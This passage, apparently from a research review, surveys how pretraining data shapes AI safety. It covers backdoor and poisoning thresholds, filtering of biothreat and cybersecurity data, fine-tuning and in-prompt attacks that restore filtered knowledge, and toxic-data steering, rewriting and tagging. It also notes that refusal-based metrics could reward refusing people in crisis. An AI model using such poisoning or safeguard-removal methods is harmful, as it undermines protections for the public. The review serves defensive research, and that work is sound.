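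The same problem affects Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. They fine-tuned four language models on sets of 50, 100 or 200 examples and measured how closely the changes in the models' parameters resembled those caused by purely harmful training. The share of harmful examples explained 92–97% of the variation in this measure, and their number explained 61–76%. But every run lasted 100 steps, so the share also determined how many harmful examples the model saw, counting repeats. The measure describes the parameters, so a developer would still need to test behaviour.

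Stronger evidence that repeated exposure is not enough comes from a study of factual knowledge. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and trained models with 70 million parameters. When the biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less, the models learned almost none of them. Above 30%, accuracy climbed steadily. At 20%, accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

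Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model can't store everything, and training favours whatever reduces the total loss most, so the model may never learn facts from a portion that makes up only a small share of the data. The critical share falls as models grow, which helps explain why larger models learn rarer facts.

One model learned a backdoor from 250 documents, yet another saw a biography 3,000 times and learned nothing from it. This is probably because a backdoor is one simple pattern, while the biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying the complexity of a planted behaviour at a fixed count and share.

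### Setting a threshold

These results don't support a single safe percentage. A percentage is a reasonable unit for content spread widely through a corpus, such as violent imagery, but a generous limit would do little. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, cutting the unsafe share of the training data from 9.6% to 5% would have reduced unsafe outputs by less than one percentage point, while removing the last 1.2% would have reduced them by about four points, with no measurable loss of image quality. Most of that gain disappeared after further training on about 3,000 harmless images, when the model originally trained without unsafe data produced 25.3% unsafe outputs, compared with 26.6% for the one trained on the unfiltered corpus.

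For a narrow behaviour with little competing text, the limit should be a count of documents rather than a share of the corpus. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus has up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. A limit of one document in a million would permit 5,900 documents, more than 20 times the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues' backdoor. A fixed percentage would also permit more documents as the corpus grows. A count is probably the right limit for instructions for making a pathogen, since little other text covers the same steps, but none of these experiments tested dangerous knowledge. The finding that 100 documents failed to produce gibberish also doesn't show that 100 is a safe number for anything else.

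To add a behaviour or knowledge, a developer needs a minimum amount of data rather than a maximum. That minimum depends on the purpose. Tice and colleagues changed how a model behaves with 1% synthetic documents, but that share may be far too small to teach a small model thousands of facts. Gu and colleagues got better results at low shares by including fewer facts and repeating each more often. More repetition doesn't always help, though. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tested whether safety text late in pretraining keeps later training from weakening a model's refusals. On one benchmark, the erosion score was 51.2 after ordinary web text, 35.3 after a single pass through 219 million tokens of safety text, and 35.7 after the same safety text was repeated to fill 500 million tokens.

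A developer should first decide what rate of unwanted behaviour is acceptable, then look for the data threshold that achieves it by training models at several shares and at least two corpus sizes. The larger corpus should get longer runs, as in real development. The test runs should use the intended mixture, because Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 lists looked harmless when tested alone. The runs should also include models of more than one size, because a pilot model below Gu and colleagues' critical point would show no effect from data that a larger model would learn.

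## Does leaving a dangerous topic out of the data keep the ability out of the model?

To keep models from learning dangerous information, such as how to make a pathogen or a chemical weapon, several teams have deleted the topic from the corpus before training. The resulting models have much less knowledge of the deleted topic and nearly as much of everything else. However, anyone who can train such a model further, or give it the deleted documents, can restore much of the missing knowledge.

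### Finding the documents

A pretraining corpus holds at least hundreds of millions of documents, so having a capable model read each one carefully would take too much computation. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore filtered their corpus in two stages. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers related to biological threats, then searched every document for those terms, which takes little computation. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, 91.6% of the pretraining documents, stayed in the corpus without further checks. The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, which estimated the probability that each one was hazardous. The classifier is needed because the term search can't distinguish advice to cover your cough from a laboratory protocol when both mention pathogens.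 The whole process used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

How much text such a filter removes depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so their usual threshold dropped any document that the classifier gave more than about a 1% probability of being hazardous. With a threshold of 50%, the two stages removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two listed terms, which removed 8.42% of documents. By the classifier's estimates, about eight in nine of those documents were more likely to be harmless than hazardous, a kind of error that is hard to avoid when hazardous documents are rare.

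### What the filtered models did not know

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions written by experts. The questions cover biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, so the test is a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

A model can also do fairly well on the test without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and the unfiltered model was trained only far enough to reach 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two harder versions. One leaves out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

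| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

When each answer was scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they lost 42–50% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from test-taking skill, since a model that sees all the options can rule out implausible ones. With fewer than 1,100 questions, the differences between the three filters are too small to rank them. Filtering lowered general knowledge scores by at most 1.7 points.

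The results show that filtering can keep a model of this size from learning a body of facts, which is a necessary part of making it unhelpful to someone trying to make a weapon. But even a score of 25% would not show that a model could not help, because the test covers factual recall, while a real project would also involve planning experiments, interpreting images and using software. The models also had no training as assistants.

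### What a 33% reduction means

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried the same approach on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported that filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% "relative compared to random baseline performance". The test again had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%, and the reduction is

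(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

Out of 1,000 questions, the filtered model would answer 308 correctly and the unfiltered model 337, while guessing alone would get about 250 right. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, which means k fell from 11.6% to 7.7%. Filtering therefore removed a third of the few answers the unfiltered model knew. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could easily be 28% or 39%.

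Developers have to judge a filter by the model it produces, because a classifier's test scores can mislead. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on synthetic documents, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a classifier that flags every harmful document and nothing else. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check on what the small model had flagged. The model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

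An obvious objection to all such filters is that they also remove useful science. Chen and colleagues found that aggressive filtering hurt performance in chemistry and biology most. At the threshold behind the 33% figure, they saw no significant drop in those subjects, general knowledge, prose or code. This is encouraging, but the filtered model retained two-thirds of the unfiltered model's harmful knowledge, and we can't tell from their experiment how much removing the rest would harm its other abilities.

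### Removing words instead of documents

A developer can reduce that drawback by removing only the dangerous part of a document. A model can learn a surprising amount from short passages. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases and sentences in a few of its English training documents. A developer who filters whole documents must either keep short dangerous passages or discard all the text around them.

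Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this choice by classifying every token separately. Their simpler method changes the training loss to

L(θ) = −E[ Σ_t m_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ],

where m_t is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the flagged tokens as context, but gets no practice at predicting them. The stricter method also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

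Rathi and Radford's models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They therefore tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, which is about as closely related to medicine as ordinary virology is to weapons research. For models with 521 million parameters, they varied the share of tokens filtered out from 3% to 50%. Filtering by token damaged biology less than filtering by document did when the damage to medicine was the same.

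At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The factor for document filtering was about 30. Rathi and Radford read these factors off a curve relating computation to loss for their unfiltered models. The largest of those models used only about 100 times as much computation as the smallest, so the 7,000 figure depends on extending the curve well below the smallest model. Token filtering's advantage over document filtering doesn't depend on that extrapolation. The filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams, and token filtering made answers to common health questions at least ten times less correct. Biology scores fell slightly, and other subjects were unaffected.

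Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster as they grew than filtered ones did. This trend may not continue, and Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter. The filter also became much weaker when they randomly flipped even a small share of the token labels. A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it makes the model somewhat worse at every other subject.

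A model that knows nothing about a topic might also fail to recognise it, and so be hard to train to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

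The proposed explanation for the good result is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A developer who removed all of virology could probably teach the model to refuse questions about viruses, but would find it harder to teach it to answer a nurse's question about vaccines while refusing one about making a virus more dangerous.

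### How long the ignorance lasts

When a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can train it further. The model's tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to restore an ability that was kept out. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. They also compared filtering with Circuit Breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when the dangerous topic comes up. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid Circuit Breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge. Casper said in a University of Oxford news release that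 the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

That was too strong. As the paper itself says, 300 million tokens is not a lot, and it is only about 0.05% of what the models saw in training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run would cost less than $100, and calls this the price of reversing the safeguard. The filtered models had still not caught up after that run, but a longer one would cost little more. Obtaining the documents could cost more than the training. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect genuinely hazardous text to be harder to assemble.

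Rathi and Radford's results also suggest that document filtering has a smaller advantage over post-training safeguards than O'Brien and colleagues claimed. Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to match an unfiltered one on medical text. For their largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a leading method for making a finished model forget a topic. Undoing token filtering with placeholders took 13 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues claimed a more than tenfold advantage for document filtering, but they used a different topic, different safeguards and a different measure of success.

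Durability would matter most for the largest models, and Maiwald and colleagues studied how it changes with size. They used protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids much as other language models predict missing words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, which mutations will stop a protein from working. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already leave viral data out of training as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting viral proteins, and the larger models lost more. Performance on other proteins almost didn't change.

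Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. On the measure that took longest to recover, this cost about $1 in computation at 150 million parameters, about $15 at 650 million and $47–79 at 3 billion. Much of this increase reflects the higher price of running larger models, so it doesn't necessarily mean that filtering is harder to undo in them. Between the two largest sizes, the cost of full recovery rose three- to sixfold, while the computation per token rose about fourfold. The 3-billion-parameter model may therefore have needed no more data than the smaller one. They did only one training run per setting.

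Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a fraction of pretraining, to recover the ability, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount. We can't tell from either result how much fine-tuning a model with a trillion parameters would need. For protein models, an attacker can also easily find data, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

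### Why missing information is no guarantee

Each of these figures describes one kind of attack, and a better attack could be faster. A proof that recovery must be slow would be more reassuring. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a proof can't rest on the argument that an attacker needs time to put back the information the filter removed.

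Information here means mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another. If a filter removes every harmful document and nothing else in training depends on those documents, the mutual information between them and the finished model is zero. But this result covers only the removed documents, and harmless text may still have taught the model much of what it needs for the same harmful task.

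The amount of information also doesn't determine how quickly a model learns. Rosati and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single parameter, starting at 0. It trains once on a harmful example with the label +1 or −1, and then on n harmless examples with the label 0. If each step moves the parameter a fraction η of the way to the label, it ends at

± η(1 − η)^n.

With η = 0.1, the parameter is ±0.1 if the harmful example came last and about ±0.0005 if 50 harmless examples followed it. Its sign identifies the harmful label in both cases, so it contains the same information about the label. But the model is further from the harmful behaviour in the second case, and retraining it to a given accuracy can take longer.

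Two models can respond identically to every prompt and still learn at different speeds, because different parameter values can produce the same function. Rosati and colleagues tested this on the *Deep Ignorance* models. After 293 updates, the filtered model correctly answered 58.5% of the questions used in the attack, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. When they changed the filtered model's parameters without changing its outputs or using extra data, it reached 69.3%. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one.

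They conclude that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the parameters happened to be arranged. Their data support a weaker claim. On questions held back from the attack, the altered filtered model scored 54.0%, up from 45.3%, but the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. That gap is uncertain, with three runs of each, but filtering may still have a real effect. The headline comparison also sets a sped-up filtered model against an unmodified unfiltered one, which an attacker might be able to speed up too. Still, a developer who reports that a model withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning has measured its resistance to one attack, which doesn't guarantee resistance to others.

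### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may be able to get around filtering without training the model, by supplying the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about biological threats. The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, performed well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Filtering had removed facts, but the models could still understand text and had learned plenty of ordinary biology.

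Adding Circuit Breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues did not consider this weakness very serious, because a person with a tool for finding such documents could read them without the model's help. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, has since come to worry that their paper painted "a too rosy picture", because AI systems now do much more than answer questions. He can code, but he gets much more done by having AI agents run experiments, and someone who already has the right papers on pathogens could benefit in the same way. He now considers filtering insufficient for models with public weights, and argues that developers should also find ways to stop a model from reasoning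 about a dangerous topic when it is given the information.

This objection is weaker when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can then monitor prompts and answers and control what the model retrieves. A model that lacks the dangerous knowledge also has to look up or work out more before it can help. Rathi and Radford point out that this gives a monitor more to notice.

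### Rebuilding the ability from harmless data

People used general science to work out how to make dangerous things, so a capable model might do the same. The image generator in the previous section produced unsafe images after training on none, which suggests that a model can combine harmless parts into a harmful whole. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

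The protein experiments offer the best available evidence, and it is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory results, using a rank correlation that is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed from the training data. Larger models therefore predicted better even without training on viral proteins, but the gain was only about a third as large as without filtering.

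Fine-tuning on harmless data also restored some of the missing ability. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory data for non-viral proteins only, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral proteins unrelated to the fine-tuning data, it closed 33% of the gap. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so the filtered model remained 0.091 behind.

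On the other hand, a model's knowledge of a viral family seemed to depend mostly on data about that family. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families, the models got worse on those families and hardly changed on the rest. This suggests that if access to data on the most dangerous viruses were restricted, as some have proposed, models could not easily make up for the missing data with data on other viruses.

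Predicting amino acids is very different from planning a laboratory project, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for language models that reason at length. The largest language model in these studies had 6.9 billion parameters and no training in reasoning. It could not have derived a missing technique from first principles, so its failure on questions about biological threats is weak evidence about whether a frontier model could derive one.

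### How much else has to go

A developer can make reconstruction harder by removing more of the surrounding science, but this also makes the model less useful to legitimate users. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence so far as showing that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for niche topics. They also cite OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as a case where filtering had little effect. Developers seldom say how much they filtered or how, so it is hard to tell whether the method or its execution was at fault.

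The tests in these studies probably understate how much harmless knowledge is lost. General benchmarks such as MMLU cover school and university biology, which a filter for biological threats mostly leaves in the data. A researcher developing a vaccine may need the specialised virology that the filter removes. Rathi and Radford removed medicine as an experiment, but few developers would accept a general-purpose model without medical knowledge.

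Cybersecurity is even harder, because finding a flaw in software is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model whose weights it planned to publish (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). Moonshot removed data related to cybersecurity from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve general programming skill. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. The filtered model still did better than Moonshot's previous one. A model that can write and debug complex software has probably learned much of what it needs for hacking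 from ordinary code.

For models with private weights, Rathi and Radford suggest training a model on filtered data for the public, then training a copy of it on the removed material for vetted users such as biologists. They found that the missing ability returns quickly at first with this further training, so the developer would not have to start from scratch. Most researchers could then still use a model that knows dual-use science. The approach depends on the weights staying private, because anyone who obtained the public model's weights and the right documents could train it in the same way.

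## What does a model lose if it never sees harmful material?

Developers delete documents about pathogens to keep the model ignorant of the subject. Ignorance of insults, abuse or self-harm is less obviously desirable, because users will bring these subjects up whatever the corpus contained. Several teams have therefore tried keeping harmful text, rewriting it with an explanation, or marking it. So far, these alternatives have mostly worked better than deletion for harmful speech, but deletion seems to work better than rewriting for dangerous technical facts.

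### The case for exposure

Suppose a user writes that her partner reads her messages, keeps her bank card and gets angry when she sees friends. A list of banned terms would not flag this message, because none of its words is offensive. A model trained on many accounts of controlling relationships could connect the three facts and suggest where to find help, while a model trained without them might miss the connection and offer budgeting tips.

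The evidence that exposure to toxic text helps models recognise it goes back to *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), which compared 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters. Filtering out toxic text made toxic output less likely but lowered scores on standard benchmarks. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also made the models worse at identifying toxic text.

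Li, Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that post-training teaches a model to bypass whatever produces toxic text but doesn't remove it. They reason that it may therefore be better for the model to represent toxicity clearly, so that developers can find and suppress it.

A developer could instead train the main model on clean text and have a separate classifier recognise harmful material in its conversations. This works well for blocking insults, but a classifier that flags the message about the bank card can't answer it. If the weights are public, users can also run the model without the classifier.

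### Adding a toxic forum to a clean corpus

A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts share space. Li, Chen and colleagues measure how much concept i overlaps with others by its entanglement,

E_i = max_{j≠i} |v_i · v_j|,

where v_i is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction the model uses for concept i. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another or is its exact opposite. If toxicity and religion overlap by 0.8, reducing the model's activity by one unit along the toxicity direction also reduces it by 0.8 along the religion direction. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its data increased, until it was close to the average of about 0.8 for the other features.

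To test this, Li, Chen and colleagues trained language models of about a billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text. They then added 4chan posts until these made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data, and trained two models at each share. They kept the amount of clean text fixed, so the models given more toxic text also trained on more text overall.

They looked for toxicity inside the models by training a linear classifier on the activity of each of the 384 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each classifier had to tell toxic from harmless statements about demographic groups. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% toxic text than in the clean one, but more of the toxic model's heads gave especially accurate classifiers. This matters for steering, which shifts the activity of the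 30 heads with the most accurate classifiers away from toxicity as the model writes.

The table shows how toxic an automatic scorer rated the models' output, on a scale from 0 to 100. ToxiGen prompts are about demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts are sentence openings chosen to draw out toxic continuations. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean corpus | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean corpus | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
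|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the five corrections it was less toxic than the clean model. Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it left the two models almost equally good at predicting ordinary text, with losses of 2.63 and 2.65. The score of 2.6 under strong steering is less impressive because the model's loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which is like going from choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 25. The gain from supervised fine-tuning was small.

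The best share for steering was 10%. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the steered clean model. Li, Chen and colleagues don't offer 10% as a general rule. They also tested strings of text optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, these worked 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the other, but with 200 prompts the difference could be due to chance.

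These results are good evidence that training on toxic text can make toxicity easier to suppress, at least in small models. They are weaker evidence that the models respond well, since an irrelevant answer can also have a low toxicity score. The benefit also depends on someone applying the steering. If a developer published the weights, a user could turn the steering off and would have a more toxic model than one trained on clean text.

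### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the information in harmful pages without the harmful text itself. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, mostly educational web pages, with some code and mathematics.

Maini and colleagues first scored the web pages for safety, from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). One scorer was a small classifier trained on 10,000 examples that a GPT-4 model had rated, and the other was a general language model with written instructions. Each page received the higher of the two scores, because they preferred false alarms to missing harmful pages. On their scale, a mild swear word scores 1, a brief mention of self-harm 3, and encouragement of self-harm 4. Such scores can be badly wrong. One model they tried as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about sunglasses with an automatic shade,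 citing a "suggestion of self-harm".

A language model with 8 billion parameters then rewrote pages scored 1 to 3, producing more than 100 billion tokens. The new versions included lessons, podcasts and conversations between parent and child, usually aimed at pupils aged about 11 to 14. The model's instructions were to explain why each sensitive idea was sensitive and to write sentences that would be safe even out of context.

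Maini and colleagues give one example of rewriting, based on a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that racism led people to do terrible things. The opening lines leave out the city, year and number of victims, and they mention trees that don't appear in the original. Rewriting can therefore add moral context while losing or inventing facts.

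Pages scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The rewriting model then turned these dialogues into articles about ethics, which Maini and colleagues call moral education.

Finally, they inserted a special tag at a random 5% of token positions in the unsafe text. When the model generates text, a search method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations, estimates how likely the tag is to come next in each, and discards the half where the tag is most likely.

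After ordinary safety training, the standard model complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests. The differences appeared after further fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics, which weakens safety training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All pages as found | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten pages | 33.6% |
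| Adding refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education | 23.0% |
| Adding tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% |

The paper's text gives 20.0% for the moral education row, but its chart gives 23.0%. The text also says moral education brought the largest gain, but it brought the smallest by either figure. Rewriting lowered the success rate by 10.2 points, refusal dialogues by 8.5, and moral education by 2.1 or 5.1. The last step lowered it most, by about 15 points, but also changed how the model generates text. Adding the tags only in fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

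Surprisingly, deleting every page with a score above 0 made the model slightly more compliant than leaving the corpus alone. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of exposure to harm from that of practice at refusing it. They added each ingredient on top of the previous ones, so they never tested the original corpus with only refusal dialogues added. A model trained on that mix might have done just as well without any rewriting.

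Deletion also caused no obvious loss of general ability. The average over nine benchmarks was 42.8% for the model trained on all pages, 42.7% with safe pages only and 43.5% with rewritten pages. On a trivia test, the scores were 35.2%, 34.6% and 33.0% respectively. These differences are small, but they give no sign that rewriting recovered facts that deletion had lost.

The protection also holds only under fairly mild pressure. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, fine-tuned the public version of the model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, and with more than 60% when they used SafeBeam.

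### When to begin

Maini and colleagues changed the corpus from the first token. Members of the same team later asked whether a model should learn from ordinary text first (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). They again trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model trained from the start on the mixture with rewritten pages, refusals and tags. Two others trained on safe pages only, then switched to the mixture after 20% or 60% of training. A fourth trained only on safe pages throughout, which amounts to filtering.

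The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest both before and after post-training. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, which had the clearest effect, starting at about 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best in all three cases, probably because the method needs a reliable association between the tag and harmful text. Later starts did better only against optimised attack strings, where 20% and 60% beat both 0% and no switch. Under ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference to those attacks.

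Starting early didn't make the models much less helpful. With ordinary sampling, models that started early complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, though a larger share of their remaining answers were helpful. A linear classifier could also separate safe from harmful text more easily in these models, especially those trained with tags.

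Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic command of language. However, a model that starts later also sees less of the altered data. Starting 60% of the way through training leaves 240 billion tokens of the new mixture, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20%. Sam and colleagues reply that more altered data did not consistently make models safer, so timing must matter too. But there could be a best amount of altered data, as there was for 4chan text, and this would produce the same pattern. Settling the question would require keeping the amount fixed and changing only when the model sees it.

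Until then, a developer who controls how the model generates text has some reason to start at the beginning of training and use tags. If other people will fine-tune the model and run it in the ordinary way, starting about a fifth of the way through training looks better.

### Remove, keep as found or add context?

For hazardous technical knowledge, the closest comparison is an artificial world built by Li, Tang and colleagues. They invented drugs and health effects, then trained models of 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens describing which drugs cause which effects. They counted a sentence as harmful only if it started with a dangerous effect and then named a drug that causes it, as in an answer to someone who wants to hurt another person. They treated a sentence that started with the drug and then named the effect, like a warning in a medicine's leaflet, as acceptable.

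All the models learned to refuse direct requests for harm. Li, Tang and colleagues then attacked them in two separate ways, by supplying the first words of an answer and by fine-tuning them on harmless data. When the harmful sentences had been removed, the first attack succeeded 30.6% of the time and the second 43.2%. The models could apparently work backwards from the leaflet-style warnings to find which drug would cause a given injury. Rewriting the harmful sentences to describe the effect as dangerous led to higher success rates than removing them, at 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

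This favours removing material over rewriting it when the facts themselves are dangerous, and it is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering lowered scores on biological threats. The drug test is small and used simple templates, and a rewrite that left out the operative details might have done better. But Maini and colleagues told their rewriting model "Don't eliminate any of the ideas", which is sensible for a page about a massacre but would tell the model to keep the dangerous details in a page about growing a virus.

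Removal beat rewriting here but lost to it in *Safety Pretraining*, probably because the tests measured different things. Maini and colleagues used an automatic judge to decide whether an answer does the harmful thing requested, and its instructions don't cover whether a recipe would work. Their test therefore mostly measures willingness, while the drug test depends on facts that the model can get only from its training data. Deleting a protocol can take away knowledge without making a model any less willing to help. A developer can address both by deleting the protocol and adding dialogues that refuse requests for it. Rathi and Radford taught a model to refuse medical questions after hiding medical text from it, which suggests that filtering and refusal training are compatible.

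For harmful speech, the evidence favours keeping some of it, preferably with context or labels. Learning an insult gives a user little new power, and a model has to recognise insults to avoid them or to help someone who has received one. It is less clear whether raw or rewritten text is better. Li, Chen and colleagues did not test rewriting. *Safety Pretraining* found that rewritten pages worked better than the originals, but it measured compliance with harmful requests, not hateful output.

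Labelling pretraining text is a compromise. Li, Tang and colleagues inserted a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, after roughly every hundred words. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on this text identified 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for one that learned to give verdicts only in post-training. In the artificial drug world, adding verdicts to the filtered corpus cut the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2% with no loss of accuracy on safe questions. However, the verdicts did not protect a model with public weights. Compliance after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7.0% to 79.5% when the developer could no longer control how others fine-tuned and ran the model.

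None of these experiments tested replies to people in crisis. Their main measure counts a refusal as a successful defence against an attack, so it could reward a model for refusing to talk to someone who mentions suicide, which would fail that person. Maini and colleagues checked for unnecessary refusals, using 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, and found no increase. But that check measured only whether the model answered, not whether it would reply well to someone in distress.

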